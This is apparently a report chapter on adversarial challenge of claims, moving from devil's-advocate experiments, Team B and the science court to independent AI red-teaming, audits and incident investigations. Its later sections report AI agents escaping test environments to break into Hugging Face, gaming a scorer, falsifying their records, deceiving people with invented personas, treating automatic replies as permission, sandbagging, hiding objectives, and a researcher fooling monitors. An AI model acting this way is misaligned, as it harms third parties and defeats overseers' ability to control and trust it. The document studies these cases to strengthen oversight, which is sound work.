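A related experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), varied whether a dissenter seemed sincere while keeping the dissenter's arguments the same. Each participant considered a compensation case and read what she thought were the views of three other people, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of the others shared her preference for a low award. In the conditions with dissent, person B argued for a high one. Some participants learned that this was B's true opinion, and others that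 the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Nemeth and colleagues report that a devil's advocate in an earlier comparison mainly led people to find more support for what they already thought. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained this partly by saying that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

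Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found something similar outside the university, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option at the start, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. Confidence explained part of the effect, presumably because people are less sure of their view when they have just met a colleague who disagrees.

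### What these groups can show about expert review

In most of these experiments, people with no stake in the outcome spent a short time on a written case. Everyone in a group usually had the same papers, whereas a developer knows far more about its model than an outside challenger does. The researchers mostly scored plans by asking judges to rate them or by counting ideas, and none of them waited to see whether a plan worked.

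Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, tried to get around the last problem with a computer game in which groups ran a company. Sixteen groups were students and eight were managers, so only two groups of managers used each procedure. Groups that used dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term planning. But a company can spend too much on factories, so the higher spending does not show that these groups made better decisions. Participants were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, the reverse of what Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had found.

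The experiments are better evidence about how people react to an objection than about how often a challenger finds a real flaw, which they do not measure because nobody planted any flaws. Experts are probably no keener than students to rethink their views for a colleague who is playing devil's advocate.

Sincerity should matter much less when the challenger's point is easy to check. Suppose a devil's advocate discovers that a developer ran its biology tests on an earlier version of the model than the one it plans to release. The developer can check this in its records, whether or not the advocate privately thought the model was safe. An organisation that has to use assigned challengers should therefore give them records and time to search them. A challenger who has only the finished report will mostly produce arguments, which colleagues can dismiss as part of the role.

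### The CIA looks for a devil's advocate

On October 4, 1973, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint report that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours remained unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger that the analysts needed some automatic challenge to their consensus.

General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. In January 1974 he told Colby that the idea was worth more experiments. He was particularly interested in estimates that the agencies passed unanimously year after year. For those, he suggested adding an annex with a dissent that readers could see was artificial.

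Colby's staff then interviewed current and former intelligence managers, most of whom disliked the idea. Some said an advocate who is playing a role takes more and more extreme positions, since everybody knows it is an act. One asked what a policymaker should do with an opposing view that the agencies had no reason to believe. Many thought analysts and their supervisors should argue out their differences while they were still drafting.

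That last proposal is sensible if the drafters disagree, but it would not have helped much in October 1973, when too many of them agreed. Even some sceptics accepted a devil's advocate for cases where being wrong would do great harm to the United States. The AI safety claims that most need a devil's advocate also fit that description.

Colby's staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect. His initiative never led to a formal system. Marchio credits the failed attempt with encouraging later ones, including the Red Cell, a group the CIA set up after the September 11 attacks to challenge its own assumptions.

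### Team B

In 1976 sincere dissenters challenged the CIA's assessment of the Soviet Union. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who advised the White House, believed that the agency was underestimating the Soviets. It had asked Colby for a competing assessment and he had refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. Three outside panels got access to the agency's secret material. Two studied technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategy and aims, and it is the panel usually called Team B.

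Its report acknowledged that the organisers had chosen members who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did. They included Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate arms control treaties with Moscow, and Daniel Graham, who had retired from the army. In some ways they were excellent challengers. They believed what they said and could interpret the evidence. When they met the CIA's analysts that November, they easily outargued them, though some of the analysts were not long out of graduate school.

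The panel's predictions were much less impressive. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had fewer than half that number. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. An opponent who can treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment will object to any reassuring estimate, even a correct one.

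An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s had generally exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. Pipes continued to defend Team B, mainly because he thought it was right that Soviet generals planned to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. Soviet military writings offer some support for this claim, but it is much harder to check than an estimate of bomber numbers.

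In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the choice of Team B's members because they represented only one side of the debate about the Soviet Union. No panel argued that the CIA had overestimated the threat. Bush could have appointed one to do so, given it the same access as Team B, and had the two panels reply to each other in writing. He would then have had some way to tell which of Team B's objections came from the evidence and which came from the selection of its members.

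### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, worried that scientists advising the government were passing off their political views as facts. In 1967 he proposed an institution that would judge disputed scientific questions separately from the policy decision. In 1976 a task force he chaired published a detailed procedure that became known as the science court.

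An agency facing a decision would first identify the factual questions on which the decision depended. Each side would have a case manager who believed in its position and who would publish a list of factual claims. The opposing manager could accept or challenge each claim. If the two could not agree on new wording for a challenged claim, they would present evidence and cross-examine each other in public. The judges would be able scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would publish their factual conclusions and state what remained uncertain, but would make no recommendation to the agency.

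Judges would be fairly well suited to deciding some parts of an AI safety claim, such as whether a developer's test could have revealed a dangerous ability, or whether a model had crossed one of the developer's red lines. They could not decide whether a one-in-ten-million annual chance of a disaster is acceptable, because that depends on how much risk the public should bear.

Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from policy cleanly. Somebody has to choose which facts the court considers, and the choice can favour one side. Whether a chemical counts as safe depends partly on how much proof people demand. The critics also expected the public to treat a ruling on the facts as a ruling on the policy. Others thought that cross-examination rewards the better debater, and that an official verdict could discourage further research on an open question.

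Kantrowitz replied, fairly, that officials cannot wait for the research to finish. They will act on some version of the facts, and without a public procedure they can pick whichever experts they like.

A conference in September 1976 brought the idea of a science court a lot of attention, but no federal agency adopted it. The following year, Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota proposed one for a dispute between farmers and electricity companies over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed on terms. Getting parties to agree to take part was probably a bigger obstacle than the philosophical objections. An agency had little to gain from letting outsiders rule publicly on its facts, and a party that expected to win by other means had no reason to take part.

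### The Climate Working Group

In 2017 Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under-secretary in President Obama's Energy Department, proposed a "red team" exercise for climate science. A red team would criticise a major climate assessment, a "blue team" of its defenders would answer, and the exchange would continue in public until readers could see where the two sides still disagreed. Officials in the first Trump administration considered the idea but never carried it out.

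In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose Koonin and four others, whom he called the Climate Working Group, to write a review of climate science. The other four were John Christy and Roy Spencer, atmospheric scientists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville; Judith Curry, a climatologist formerly at Georgia Tech; and Ross McKitrick, a Canadian economist. All five had publicly criticised mainstream climate assessments. Wright said he wanted to encourage debate and had not controlled their conclusions.

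In its report, which came out on July 29, the group argued, among other things, that warming from carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the group's work in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars.

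More than 85 scientists responded in a review of over 400 pages. They said the group had picked out convenient evidence and misrepresented some of the research it cited. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since strengthened.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires the government to balance the membership of its advisory committees and open their meetings and records to the public. After Wright dissolved the group in September, the government argued that this left the court nothing to decide. On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law in setting up and running the group. He did not rule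 on the climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed the 2009 finding in February anyway, mainly on legal grounds.

#### How an official view becomes a challenge

The five authors were real dissenters among climate scientists, and they presumably believed what they wrote. But Wright, who was not a climate scientist, belonged to an administration that already wanted to repeal the 2009 finding, and the group gave it reasons to do so. A challenger to that decision would have thought the finding was correct.

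Whether someone is a challenger depends on the decision being made, so an official can present a favoured view as a challenge by describing it as opposition to somebody else. Team B did challenge the official estimate, and the CIA's analysts at least had a chance to respond before Bush received the final version. The Energy Department published the working group's report before inviting comments. Koonin's 2017 proposal would have been a better procedure because it included a blue team to answer the critics.

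The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a government wants a powerful model on the market quickly, but its own testers report that the model helps people attack computer networks. Officials then appoint a "red team" of people who have long argued that AI risks are exaggerated to review the report. The red team might find real mistakes. But the developer and the officials, who already favoured release, would have another ally, while the testers might have nobody to argue their side. A government that wanted to punish a developer could use a panel of alarmed critics in the same way.

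A balance requirement like the one in the 1972 law makes this harder. It would help more if the official who wants a particular answer did not choose the members, and if the people being criticized could reply before the decision. An outsider could check both conditions without knowing anything about climate models or AI.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants disagreed most strongly about AI, and months of discussion did little to change their minds. One possible explanation was that they had not spent long enough on each other's arguments. The institute tested this with a smaller project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

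The project had eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting shorter-term events, and the other two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, where they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk.

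The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance of AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
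| Median year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small movement was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the policy response as their reason.

Both groups could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. The organisers gave the skeptics readings about AI risk and sessions with experts who worried about it, but they describe no matching programme of skeptical reading for the concerned group. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, also suggested some of the readings and some of the concerned participants. If anything, this imbalance should have raised the skeptics' estimates of the risk, but those estimates hardly changed.

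#### Where the disagreement was

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030. A crux can be useful without bringing people closer to agreement. In one example from the study, a concerned participant starts with an estimate of 25% and sees a 20% chance of some event. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 25%, as they should if she is consistent. But she can expect the answer to move her estimate by an average of about 7.5 points, up or down.

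One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opponents was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, who started 22.7 points apart, learning the answer would reduce the gap by only about 5% on average, to about 21.5 points.

Most of the remaining disagreement concerned the longer term and how people reason. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments, and to the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned.

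The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if one question could settle such a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on narrower questions report changing their minds more often. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

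This is somewhat encouraging for AI safety claims, since most of them are narrower than claims about the fate of humanity by 2100. A developer and a critic who disagree about whether a model can help an amateur make a virus could agree on the experiment, the scoring and what result would change each one's mind. The skeptics in the 2023 project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views, although theory had not. But the critic would need the developer's cooperation to run the test.

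Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress on at least one notable question, when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected this in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration, by contrast, will not have answers until 2030.

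## Independent red teams that test AI systems

To challenge a claim that a model is too weak to help an amateur make a virus, a critic has to test the model. In AI red-teaming, people try to make an AI system do what its developer wants to prevent. The term comes from military exercises, and computer security specialists later used it for hired hackers who attack a client's network. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants in its December 2024 workshop generally agreed that AI red-teaming uses adversarial methods, but that the field had no best practices (CSET, 2025).

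People also use the term "red teaming" for capability elicitation, which means finding out the most a system can do. Testers can use it to check a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and they should switch off any safeguards that would hide that ability. If the developer claims instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, the testers have to leave them on and try to defeat them.

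Testing an AI system differs from checking the developer's tests or reviewing the developer's safety argument. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 40% on a virology test, below a red line of 60%, and concludes that release is safe. A red team would write its own problems for the model and see how much dangerous help the model gives. Someone checking the developer's tests would rerun them, or ask whether they measure the skills a would-be virus maker lacks. A reviewer of the argument would ask whether a score below 60% supports the conclusion. METR (2026) did this kind of review for Anthropic's argument about automated research.

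According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reviewers who study only the design of a test will not notice that the developer ran it incorrectly, and those who read only the safety argument are less likely than a red team to find a new way to defeat a safeguard.

### When a red team acts as an advocate

Many red teams work for the developer as employees or contractors. If they find that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, they tell the engineers, who may fix the problem or decide that it can wait. The executive who approves the release may learn only that red-teaming took place, and CSET warns that people often take that fact as an assurance of safety.

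A red team becomes a substitute advocate when its findings reach whoever must decide on the developer's claim, and the developer has to answer them before that decision. The developer could repair the system, narrow its claim, or explain why the finding does not matter. A nuclear company has to answer a contention once a licensing board accepts it, but American and British AI developers have no comparable duty to answer a red team. Publishing the findings puts some pressure on a developer, but the developer can still ignore them.

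### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tested the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. The engagement had the usual stages, and METR describes them more frankly than is typical.

The companies had not made a common safety claim for METR to test, so METR chose a question that any such claim would have to address. It asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission, and if so, how hard it would be for the company to find it and shut it down.

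According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR its most capable internal model and that model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which it works through a problem. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored their agents. METR ran several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and looked at incidents the companies had reported. In a separate project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour.

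The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published it in May. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months, so the assessment's reassuring conclusions were already becoming outdated when outsiders first read them.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week early but could not veto it. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without any announcement, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with developers.

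METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

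The researcher inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But a model doing the same would have had to plan in its chain of thought, and METR thinks monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A developer could fairly cite this work to claim that it could stop its own agents if they acted against it, but not that they would never try.

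Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses in its monitoring. The terms METR describes did not require any of the four companies to answer the public report, and no official was waiting for their answers to make a decision. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What a clean result can rule out

What a red team's silence is worth depends partly on what the developer let the testers see.

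| What the testers receive | What they can look for | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The product as customers use it | Harmful help that an ordinary user could get | Dangerous abilities behind the safeguards |
| The model with safeguards off | The model's full ability | Whether the safeguards work, and what better tools or more training would add |
| The model's raw chain of thought | Signs that it recognises a test or plans to cheat | Problems that leave no trace in its written reasoning |
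| The model's weights and training data | A hidden objective and where it came from | Risks that depend on how people use the model |
| Company records and interviews with staff | How the company uses and monitors the model | Whatever the company did not record or hand over |

These kinds of access can't be ranked from least to most, because each can reveal things the others miss. A team with the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, could study them for months without learning that the company gives the model administrator passwords, while a team that had read every company record could still miss that the model performs better with a different prompt.

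The developer's report should say what access the testers had and for how long, because "an outside team found no serious problems" could describe three months of testing with access to the model's weights or an afternoon with the ordinary product.

### How often auditors find a planted problem

In an auditing game, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask others to look for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran one at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

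Researchers gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, the automated systems that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those biases, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

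Four teams had three days to investigate a model with an objective they knew nothing about. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters a lot, but it cannot show how much, because only one team had limited access and a more skilful team might have succeeded with it. The three successful teams could also search the training data for documents that described the planted behaviour. Real auditors would usually lack this advantage, because a model that picks up a bad objective by accident probably will not have been trained on documents that explain it.

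Later work supports this doubt. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country. An automated auditor found the behaviour more easily when the model had learned it from documents rather than from examples. Extra training to keep a model from confessing made the behaviour harder to find. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped in some cases. But the auditor did best with tools that only let it question the model from outside, which suggests that more access helps only if the auditor can use it.

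In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried an automated auditor on the model from the Marks game. A single investigation identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has such an objective, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. By the formula given earlier for a challenger's silence, the chance falls only to 27% if a single investigation finds nothing, and to 20% if the pooled investigations find nothing.

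Auditors sometimes raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. A little extra training brought out the full ability of the sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

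This ambiguity matters little for many safety claims. If the question is whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the score after extra training is the relevant one, whatever the reason for the earlier score. The ambiguity matters more when the developer claims that the model is honest.

None of these rates transfers directly to a real audit, because researchers choose which problems to plant and the auditors usually expect to find something. A developer could still plant a few known flaws in a copy of its model before hiring a red team, and publish how many the team found along with the team's report. Readers would then have at least a rough idea of how much confidence to place in the team when it reports no problems.

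### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described them as acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's description was a limited safety claim, because it implied that the agents had cheated on a test and had no larger aim.

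On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate seven questions, including which models took part, what reasoning the agents wrote down, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI also asked the investigators to consider whether the exercises had contributed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings and describes how three investigators reached them.

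The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, some of them duplicates of the earlier ones. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. If the investigation had stopped after two days, it would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts that the final report covers.

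METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without some of its usual safeguards.

#### Where OpenAI and METR differed

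METR's main correction concerned why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to find solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check for this.

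OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR.

| Question | OpenAI's account | METR's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To look up solutions, with many also trying to satisfy the scorer | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Did impossible tasks contribute? | Yes. 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved | Yes. They led agents to search widely for ways to cheat |
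| Did agents try to falsify their own records? | Its summary does not discuss this | Yes. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications |
| Did OpenAI miss earlier warnings? | Yes, from late May onwards | Outside the agreed scope |
| Would OpenAI's other safeguards have helped? | Yes. Its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in | Outside the agreed scope |

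METR confirmed that the agents were trying to pass their tests and found no sign of a wider goal. But its finding about falsified records seriously qualifies OpenAI's milder description in July. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer, not a human investigator. Even so, anyone investigating such an incident depends on those records, and METR could not rule out subtler changes that it had missed.

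The most reassuring claims in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are about its safeguards. In addition to its claim about the earlier alarm, the company says that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Both claims come from tests that OpenAI designed after the incident, when it knew what to look for. METR had agreed not to examine the safeguards. A reader who knows only that independent investigators studied the incident could easily think the investigators had checked these claims too.

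Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's own technical report, which disclosed several signs that the company had missed or failed to act on before the breach. One OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. METR could not have found this failure within the scope it had agreed to. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations that also trace the causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

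#### How far to trust the findings

The investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A later investigation could reduce the problem by also using another developer's model and comparing the results.

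OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that, while editing, it considered whether a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its findings.

After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some training of new models, and separated its test environments more strictly from the internet. It now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken. These changes are substantial, but they are hard to attribute to METR because OpenAI also had its own investigation and outside security advisers, and was preparing for a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

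### The UK institute's tests

In late July AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so it could see the most the models could do.

On July 28 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. They stopped the tests within about an hour and later found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

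The results contradicted AISI's own assumption that a model with normal safety training did not need to be told explicitly to leave real people alone, though nobody had set out to test a safety claim. AISI adds that errors in some prompts made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may have pushed the agents towards worse behaviour. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

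Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and these percentages are only a rough guide to how often either model would misbehave.

The other five models shared the remaining 44 runs, and AISI recorded no such behaviour from them. If they had about nine runs each, this is weak evidence in their favour, because a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 39% chance of not misbehaving in nine runs.

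OpenAI replied that the instructions had identified the networks the agents could attack and had named several systems that were off limits. This is consistent with AISI's account, which says only that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the open internet in this way or deceiving people. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reported that Anthropic began its own investigation. Noqta (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to review network access, isolation and the rules for stopping a test in high-risk outside evaluations.

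AISI is also changing its own practice by restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checking that tasks have a legitimate solution. It said it intended to have METR review the incident. In July, AISI relied partly on a stranger's good judgement to contain the model. Outside testers take on part of that job when they ask a developer to remove its safeguards.

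#### GPT-6 Astra

AISI then applied what it had learned when it tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. This time other AI models simulated the whole setting, including the internet, so the agent could not reach anything real. AISI again switched off the filters. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

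GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automatic.

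AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear instructions may therefore explain some of the behaviour in these tests, but they cannot explain all of it.

It is harder to say how Astra would behave outside a simulation. AISI's main concern is that the model may have noticed signs that the setting was artificial and changed its behavior in response. It might have acted more freely because nothing seemed real, or more cautiously because it seemed to be under observation.

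AISI had removed the safeguards designed to block this behaviour, so the test did not contradict a claim that Astra is safe with its usual safeguards. But to support that claim, OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards work, because it could not rely on the model to stay within its instructions. AISI published its findings on September 28, too late for outsiders to use them to contest OpenAI's release of Astra. AISI had based its scenarios on earlier incidents, and it says that finding kinds of failure that no previous model has shown is still unsolved.

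## Outside reviewers who attack a written safety argument

A red team needs access to the model, but an external reviewer can find some faults in a safety claim by reading the developer's written argument. The developer may have left out an important risk, relied on a false premise, or drawn too strong a conclusion from a test. A reviewer can point these out even if every test result in the document is correct.

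### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of outsiders critiqued the argument.

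The six team members each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the team started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

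Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in) and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The company then argued from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, so a critic has to cast doubt on a premise or show that the claim is too vague to assess.

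#### Fix the claim and its scope

The reviewers first tried to establish what Google DeepMind was claiming. It had not defined severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might connect to it.

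A model that drafts code for one careful research team has far fewer ways to do harm than the same model with permission to edit the software behind Gmail. A reviewer who doesn't ask which use the company plans may approve the safety claim for the first while the company adopts the second.

A safety case also needs a stated condition under which it no longer holds. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so the developer will presumably keep increasing it, and each increase weakens the safety case. The reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate its case.

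They also made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, so that they would not depend on the company's. Some of these involve no scheming, such as when staff rely on a model that makes ordinary mistakes. In others, one model weakens the company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness.

#### Check the logic and list defeaters

Two members of the team went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch, and then criticised each other's work. They recorded their doubts as defeaters and marked the steps that each defeater affected.

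A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, which might still be true.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example of a rebutting defeater. Google DeepMind had assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But CrowdStrike, a computer security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines with one faulty update. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. Nobody at the company had to deceive anyone, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary checks failed to stop it.

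The reviewers' other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty code in 2012 and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. This example is weaker, because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

Google DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents, and that a model trying to cause a similar incident on purpose would still have to make a harmful change look routine. That would take some stealth, but perhaps no more than an ordinary programmer has. The CrowdStrike example therefore refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it and suggests that the company set its threshold for dangerous stealth too high. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could meet a lower threshold.

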